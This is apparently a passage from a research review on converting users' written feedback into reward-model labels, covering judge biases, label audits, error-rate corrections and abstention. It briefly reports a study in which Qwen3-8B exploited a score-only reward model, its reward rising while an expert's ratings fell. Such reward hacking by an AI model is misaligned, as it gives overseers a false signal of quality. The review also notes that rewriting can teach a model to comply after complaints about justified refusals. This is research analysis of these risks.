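Vaguer comments helped less. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain on planted errors was about 9 points when the comment explained the fix, 6 when it only described the problem, and 3 when it only said that the response was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were about 32, 17 and 10 points. Even with the fix in its prompt, Qwen3-8B failed on 19% of the planted errors. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes similar resistance to feedback in older models, including Claude 3.7. It rules out several explanations, such as the models' confidence in their first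 answers, but doesn't find the cause.

Across all the real cases, the judge preferred the revisions written without the comment, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that judges favour stylistic polish and overlook corrections they couldn't have made themselves. If so, Liu and colleagues' reward model may have made the same mistake.

### Where the argument holds

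The evidence on planted errors is good because the researchers knew what was wrong. Human annotators also agreed well with the judge about whether a revision had fixed the error (kappa 0.81). But when only one version was correct, the judge often chose the incorrect one.

Another result suggests that style contributes more to the problem than a lack of ability does. When the judge compared each original response with its corrupted copy, it preferred the original about 98% of the time. The cases in the table's first row that only the comment solved make up about 10% of the planted errors, so the judge must have recognised most of those errors when nothing else differed. But it seems to have missed them when the two revisions also differed in other ways.

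The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. The kappa of 0.24 mentioned earlier comes from only 63 of the judge's decisions about whether a revision addressed the comment. If the judge and the annotators each accepted about 60% of the revisions, that kappa means they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. The 34% and 54% in the table depend on the judge's decisions, because those decisions determine which revision should have won.

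Random mistakes can't explain the whole gain, though, because they would produce similar numbers of cases in each direction. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge found 215 cases that only the revision with the comment solved, while the totals imply only about 25 that only the other revision solved. So either the comments helped, or the judge favoured the revisions that used them.

Such a lean is plausible because the judge read the comment before deciding. One revision was written with the same comment in the prompt, while the other relied on a guess about what the user would say. The test therefore measures whether a revision did what the user later asked for, which may not make it a better answer to the original question. If a user wrongly insists on a different date, a revision that changes the date addresses the comment but makes the answer worse. The judge is instructed to check for new errors,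 but even the human annotators reported that they couldn't rule them out.

Nobody has checked by hand how often the judge chose the worse revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this too difficult because the responses were long and covered many specialist subjects. The judge's 34% on real data could therefore reflect its own mistakes, mistakes in the first test, or comments that didn't improve the answer.

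### What the argument leaves unexplained

Hiding the comment clearly affects a comparison. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that three judges were barely better than chance at spotting claims that contradicted a source document they hadn't seen. Their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% (chance is 50%), and it rose to 78% to 80% when they had the source. But unlike a source document, which settles whether a claim is supported, a user's complaint may itself be wrong.

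Liu and colleagues had already tried showing the complaint to their reward model. This removed most of the rewrites' disadvantage, which supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' criticism. But the rewrites still won slightly less than half of the comparisons, so hiding the complaint can't fully explain the disadvantage. The reward model was an older one based on Llama 3, and a stronger one might score the rewrites differently.

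The losses on WildBench are harder to attribute to the judge's errors. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same prompt, but training on the rewrites always lowered scores on WildBench and mostly raised them on the other benchmark. This could be because the judge misses more corrections on hard questions, or because the model has learned to add things nobody requested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expected the benefit to carry over to training, but they trained no models, so this remains untested.

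### Comparing words with scores

Both sides in this dispute compare using a comment with ignoring it, but whether the words are better than a label is a separate question. Ye and Benton (2026) tested that question more directly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, assessed each story in detail and scored it. Ye and Benton then trained a reward model to reproduce either the full assessment or only the score.

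Qwen3-8B learned to exploit the score-only reward model sooner than the one trained on full assessments, and its reward kept rising while the expert's opinion of the stories got worse. Training on full assessments recovered about 80% of the improvement that direct training on the expert's scores could achieve, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. This is good evidence that detailed feedback can produce a more robust reward model than scores from the same source.

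Part of the advantage may come from the reward model learning to reason before scoring. The assessments were also long and careful, unlike most chat messages. Ye and Benton trained the reward model on the words, but they still trained the policy on scores.

### Errors that remain without labels

A model that reads "better, but you ignored the second file again" can keep the repaired orders file and change only the invoices file. Text is most useful for mixed or specific comments like this one, which no single label fully captures.

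Models can still misread the user's words. If a rewriter takes "Great, now it doesn't even compile" for praise, it may leave the broken code unchanged. Self-distillation has the same weakness because it depends on how the model interprets the message. None of these methods can recover a judgement that the user never expressed, such as the disappointment behind "5 more".

Acting on a misunderstood comment can be worse than ignoring it. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions the model satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Simply asking the model to revise raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the faults raised it to 90%.

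Training on the words makes attribution errors within a response less likely, because users can name the part they mean. But the rewriting methods and self-distillation still apply each comment to the latest response, even if the user meant an earlier one.

Target errors remain too. If a user complains about a justified refusal, a rewriter may comply, and training on its response would teach the policy to comply with the next person's request. With self-distillation, if the model would comply after reading the complaint, training makes the refusal less likely even for people who don't complain. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding principles to the prompt the model is given when it reads the follow-up.

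Removing the label also makes mistakes harder to count. A researcher can compare the label "negative" with a human's judgement of the same message. In a rewrite, a misreading may change only one sentence of a long response, and in self-distillation it produces small shifts in word probabilities.

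## Checking and correcting a converter

Labels are easier to check than rewrites, but the usual check, reading a small random sample, often misses errors that affect only a small part of the data. In *WildReward*, 572 of about 186,000 labels wrongly penalised justified refusals. The probability that a random sample of 100 labels contains none of them is

(1 − 572 / 186,000)^100 ≈ 0.73.

A sample of 1,000 would contain about three, which a reviewer could easily take for isolated slips.

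### Sampling where errors matter

The same 100 checks are far more useful if they are all done on refusals. By the earlier estimate, at least 31% of the labels on refusals were wrong, so checking ten of them would find at least one wrong label more than 97% of the time.

An audit should therefore sample separately by topic, group of speakers and type of response. Fang and colleagues similarly advise social scientists to make sure that their human-labelled texts cover every subgroup they plan to compare. For feedback, the relevant subgroups are those that a reward model could learn to favour or penalise, such as refusals, long answers and code. The audit should also include messages that the converter labelled neutral, because missed comments end up among them.

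Ten topics, four groups of speakers and three types of response make 120 combinations, and checking 100 labels in each would take 12,000 human judgements. Sampling each topic, group and type separately would take only 1,700, but it could miss an error confined to one combination, such as complaints about code from people writing in a second language. Even a sample of 100 labels is barely enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%.

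To estimate the overall error rate from such samples, a developer has to weight each sample's error rate by its group's share of the dataset. If refusals make up about 1% of the dataset, 31% of their labels are wrong, and all other labels are right, the error rate for the whole dataset is about 0.3%. Equal-sized samples of refusals and other responses, combined without weighting, would show about 15%.

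### Turning an audit into a better prompt

Revising the prompt is enough to fix some error patterns. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model rated how specific students' goals were and scored seven of ten conversations one point too high. In one explanation, the model gave credit for the goal being measurable and actionable, which the prompt hadn't ruled out. After the researchers revised the prompt, agreement with the human scores rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

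A prompt revised to fit a few examples will score better on them than on new data. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the human labels into 10–20% for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing between them, and 20–30% for a final test. The final test is needed because the winning prompt's score on the labels used to choose it is partly luck.

### Errors in the human labels

Many of the human labels that audits treat as correct are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues rechecked 640 labels from four public datasets. Each label recorded whether a short text was consistent with its source. Four models, including GPT-4, relabelled the texts using four prompts each. When their combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the case without seeing either label.

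Depending on the dataset, 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers didn't recheck labels that matched the models' answers. Correcting the errors also changed the models' ranking. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth of nine.

The models' labels differed from the original labels in about 28% of cases and were right in just under half of those. When the models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, they were right more than two-thirds of the time. High-confidence disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label but a weak reason to overwrite it automatically. Overwriting improved a small classifier's performance in this study, but with user feedback, a converter that labels a dialect as anger with high confidence would copy that bias into the labels used to detect it.

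Suppose a converter gets about 95% of yes-or-no labels right, an annotator gets about 90% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of labels, so the converter will seem less accurate than it is when checked against the annotator's labels. If they tend to misread the same messages, they will agree more often, and the converter may seem more accurate than it is.

### Ambiguous comments and model mistakes

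Disagreement can also mean that a comment has no single correct label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how much of a model's error comes from such ambiguity. They have new annotators label a small sample using the model's instructions, then compare both sets of labels with the reference labels. If the annotators' error rate is h and the model's is m, the method splits the model's errors into

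due to the task = hm / (h + m), and due to the model = m² / (h + m).

With h at 20% and m at 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points of error and the model for 18. The researchers calculate this separately for labels that are one level off and those further off, since they consider one-level errors less serious. That assumption doesn't suit every satisfaction scale. In *WildReward*, "error correction" and "positive engagement" are one level apart, so a one-level error can turn a complaint into approval.

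On four educational labelling tasks, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, almost entirely because the part of the error due to the model shrank. The part due to the task changed by less than 1% between models and stayed about the same when the researchers changed the prompt or took the most common answer from five runs.

The formula itself makes this result likely. If the model's error rate falls from 30% to 20% while the annotators' stays at 20%, the part due to the model falls by 8 points and the part due to the task by 2, whatever caused the improvement. The method also uses only overall error rates, so it doesn't show whether the annotators and the model mislabeled the same comments. It gives a rough idea of how much a better model could help, but can't identify which comments are ambiguous.

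Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats a model's prediction about each item as if it were a few human labels, then adds the real ones. For example, if the model gives an 80% chance that a comment is a complaint, and past data suggest that each of its predictions is worth five labels, the prediction counts as four labels for "complaint" and one against. If three people then label the comment as not a complaint, the tally is four to four. A comment on which 100 people had split evenly would look equally uncertain, but the developer would learn far more from one more label on the first comment.

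Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, with GPT-5.6-terra as the model. Sending people the items that the model had the least information about removed 15.0 units of error, while sending those with the highest total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest human labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the more complex method.

### Correcting an average

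Sometimes a developer needs only a total, such as the share of users who complained. If a is the converter's false-positive rate and b is the share of complaints it misses, the earlier formula for observed approval also works for complaints. Solving it for the true share gives

q = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.05, b = 0.30 and 20% of messages labelled as complaints, the true share is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. Epidemiologists have long used this correction for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show how to calculate the uncertainty in the corrected estimate.

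That uncertainty can be large because the developer has to estimate a and b from human labels. With labels on 100 complaints and 100 other messages, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the corrected 23% would be statistically indistinguishable from the original 20%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then focusing further labeling on the error rate that contributes more uncertainty. In this example that is a, because most messages aren't complaints.

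When praise is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate *a* can greatly change the estimated share of praise. If a converter labels 3% of messages as praise and misses 10% of real praise, the true share is about 2.2% when *a* is 1%, 1.1% when *a* is 2%, and zero when *a* is 3%.

The correction also can't repair individual labels. In the first example, it raises the estimated number of complaints in 100 messages from 20 to about 23, but it doesn't identify which messages are complaints. The converter found about 16 of them, missed seven and wrongly flagged four other messages. A reward model trained on these labels would still learn from all 11 errors. Robust DPO applies similar algebra to the training loss, but it too relies on a constant error rate.

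### When error rates differ between groups

Using one average error rate for groups with different rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. In the earlier example of two equally satisfied groups, the converter recognised 90% of group A's complaints and 60% of group B's, so it missed 25% of complaints overall.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of complaints | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
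| Converter's labels | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Corrected with the average miss rate | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
| Corrected with each group's own miss rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw marks from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not fit both models.

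Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the correction divides by 1 − a − b, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every uncertainty. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the model's marks only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − a − b for each group. If it is close to zero, or clearly differs between groups, no correction deserves much confidence.

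### Adding a weighted human correction

Design-based supervised learning doesn't require constant error rates. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who use model labels in regressions. People label a random sample of the texts, and each text's corrected value is

model's prediction + (R / π) × (human label − model's prediction),

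where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that text for human labelling. In the full method, the prediction comes from a second model, which learns to predict human labels from the first model's labels and other information about the text.

Suppose a converter labels 200 of 1,000 messages as complaints, and a person checks 100 messages chosen at random. The person finds seven missed complaints and four false alarms, so the corrections add three complaints overall. Since π is 0.1, each correction counts ten times, and the corrected total is 200 + 10 × 3 = 230, or 23%. This is the same answer as before, but this method doesn't assume that errors are equally common in every group.

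The method also works with the uneven samples that a good audit needs. If a developer checks half of the refusals and 1% of everything else, each correction to a refusal counts twice and each correction to any other message counts 100 times. The developer must know each message's chance of being checked, and that chance can't be zero. The method therefore doesn't work on a collection of errors that users or staff happened to notice.

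In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals computed from uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time. Design-based supervised learning fixed this.

However, the corrected values can't be used individually as labels, because only their averages are meaningful. With π at 0.01, a missed complaint gets a value of 100 and a false alarm gets −99. A developer could apply the same weights to a reward model's training loss, but Egami and colleagues designed the method for regressions, and a few corrections with very large weights could make training unstable.

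### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning alongside other ways of using human labels. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by how unsure the model was, or with a program that predicted the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or mixed them and applied a statistical correction. For methods that used model labels, they chose a model at random, always used GPT-4o, or picked the model that did best on the human-labelled texts. These choices gave 21 combinations.

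Using only human labels, even as few as 100, often gave the best protection against false positives. Researchers using them found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, a related method that checks more of the texts where errors seem likely, also reduced false positives substantially. But both methods missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did.

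A low false-positive rate can mean that a method rarely finds anything. In the same study, random labels produced only 8% false positives but missed 93% of the real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, conclusions were wrong about 20% of the time, the best overall result. Using the human-labelled texts to choose the best model lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

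For a developer, this suggests using a human-labelled sample, whenever one is affordable, to answer questions such as "do refusals draw more complaints than other responses?" This doesn't extend to training a reward model on 100 labels, because the model has to learn about many kinds of response, most of which wouldn't appear in the sample.

### Letting the converter abstain

A neutral default reduces false alarms, but the complaints it misses can come mainly from one group of users. Suppose a stricter prompt lowers the share of complaints recognised from 90% to 80% in group A and from 60% to 30% in group B. If both groups complain equally often, group B's share of the recorded complaints drops from 40% to 27%. A separate "unsure" label would at least let a developer count the messages lost in each group.

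Calibrated abstention replaces the vague instruction with a measured threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that checks whether answers are correct. It uses human labels to set a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among its verdicts below a chosen limit. When its confidence falls below the threshold, the system searches the web for evidence, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a person.

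Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and people have checked 400 labels above a proposed threshold. If 10 are wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. If 16 are wrong, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be above the limit, so the developer should try a higher threshold.

A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this calibration. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) set a target of 85% agreement with people and kept the verdicts in which GPT-4 was at least 85% confident. On two of four datasets, including HH-RLHF, those verdicts fell short of the target in every run. A confidence score learned from data did much better. In one of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6-terra predicted the rolls of loaded dice. Its average reported confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice,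 but 15 when a detailed description made its predictions almost perfect.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that higher confidence stops being a reliable sign of lower risk as the number of candidate responses grows. It proposes narrowing the candidates to a shortlist before choosing one or abstaining. A converter with six labels may have a similar problem, so a confidence threshold tested only on praise and complaints might not work for it.

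Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate. A converter could get 3% of labels wrong for 90% of users and 23% wrong for the other 10%, and still meet a 5% limit. Developers who care about the smaller group need to check its error rate separately.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that a converter pass doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of abstaining. This saves money when the cheaper model is unsure about the cases it would get wrong. But when judging prose without a reference answer, every model tested was close to chance and still confident, so a confidence threshold would send few of the mistakes to the stronger model.

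### Voting

Running one model several times and taking the most common answer reduces random errors but not consistent ones, and it takes more computation. Combining answers from different models is more likely to correct the consistent errors. In Nahum and colleagues' study, adding models and prompts improved both the labels and the detection of wrong human labels.

Taking the majority label from several converters helps less when they make the same errors. If three converters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all three misread the same 10% of messages and their other errors are unrelated, the majority is right 87% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 80%.

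Keeping only unanimous labels discards more data. It tends to remove indirect comments, because different models interpret them differently. Like a neutral default, it can therefore make the remaining data cleaner but less representative.

### Asking users and guiding what they write

Of these measures, only asking the user can supply missing information. After "go back, your second answer had the wrong dates", an assistant could ask which parts of the latest answer to keep, which would prevent an attribution error. After "5 more", it could ask whether the first list was useful. None of the studies discussed so far measures how much such questions improve labels.

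Questions interrupt people, and those who reply may not be typical. Suppose 30 of 100 users were dissatisfied with the first list, and 24 of them answer the question, compared with 14 of the 70 satisfied users. Even if every answer is honest, 63% of the replies will be complaints, although only 30% of the users were dissatisfied. A developer can limit the interruptions by asking only when the answer would change the label, and can reduce the bias by asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

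Instructions given to people before they comment mainly reduce attribution errors. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' gridworld experiment, these instructions helped about as much as replacing the weakest converter with the strongest. But they also restrict what people can say. The rule against comparing attempts, for instance, excludes useful comments such as "the first version was better". A short question beside the comment box, such as "Which part should change?", would be less work for users than a list of rules, but it would also encourage complaints more than praise.
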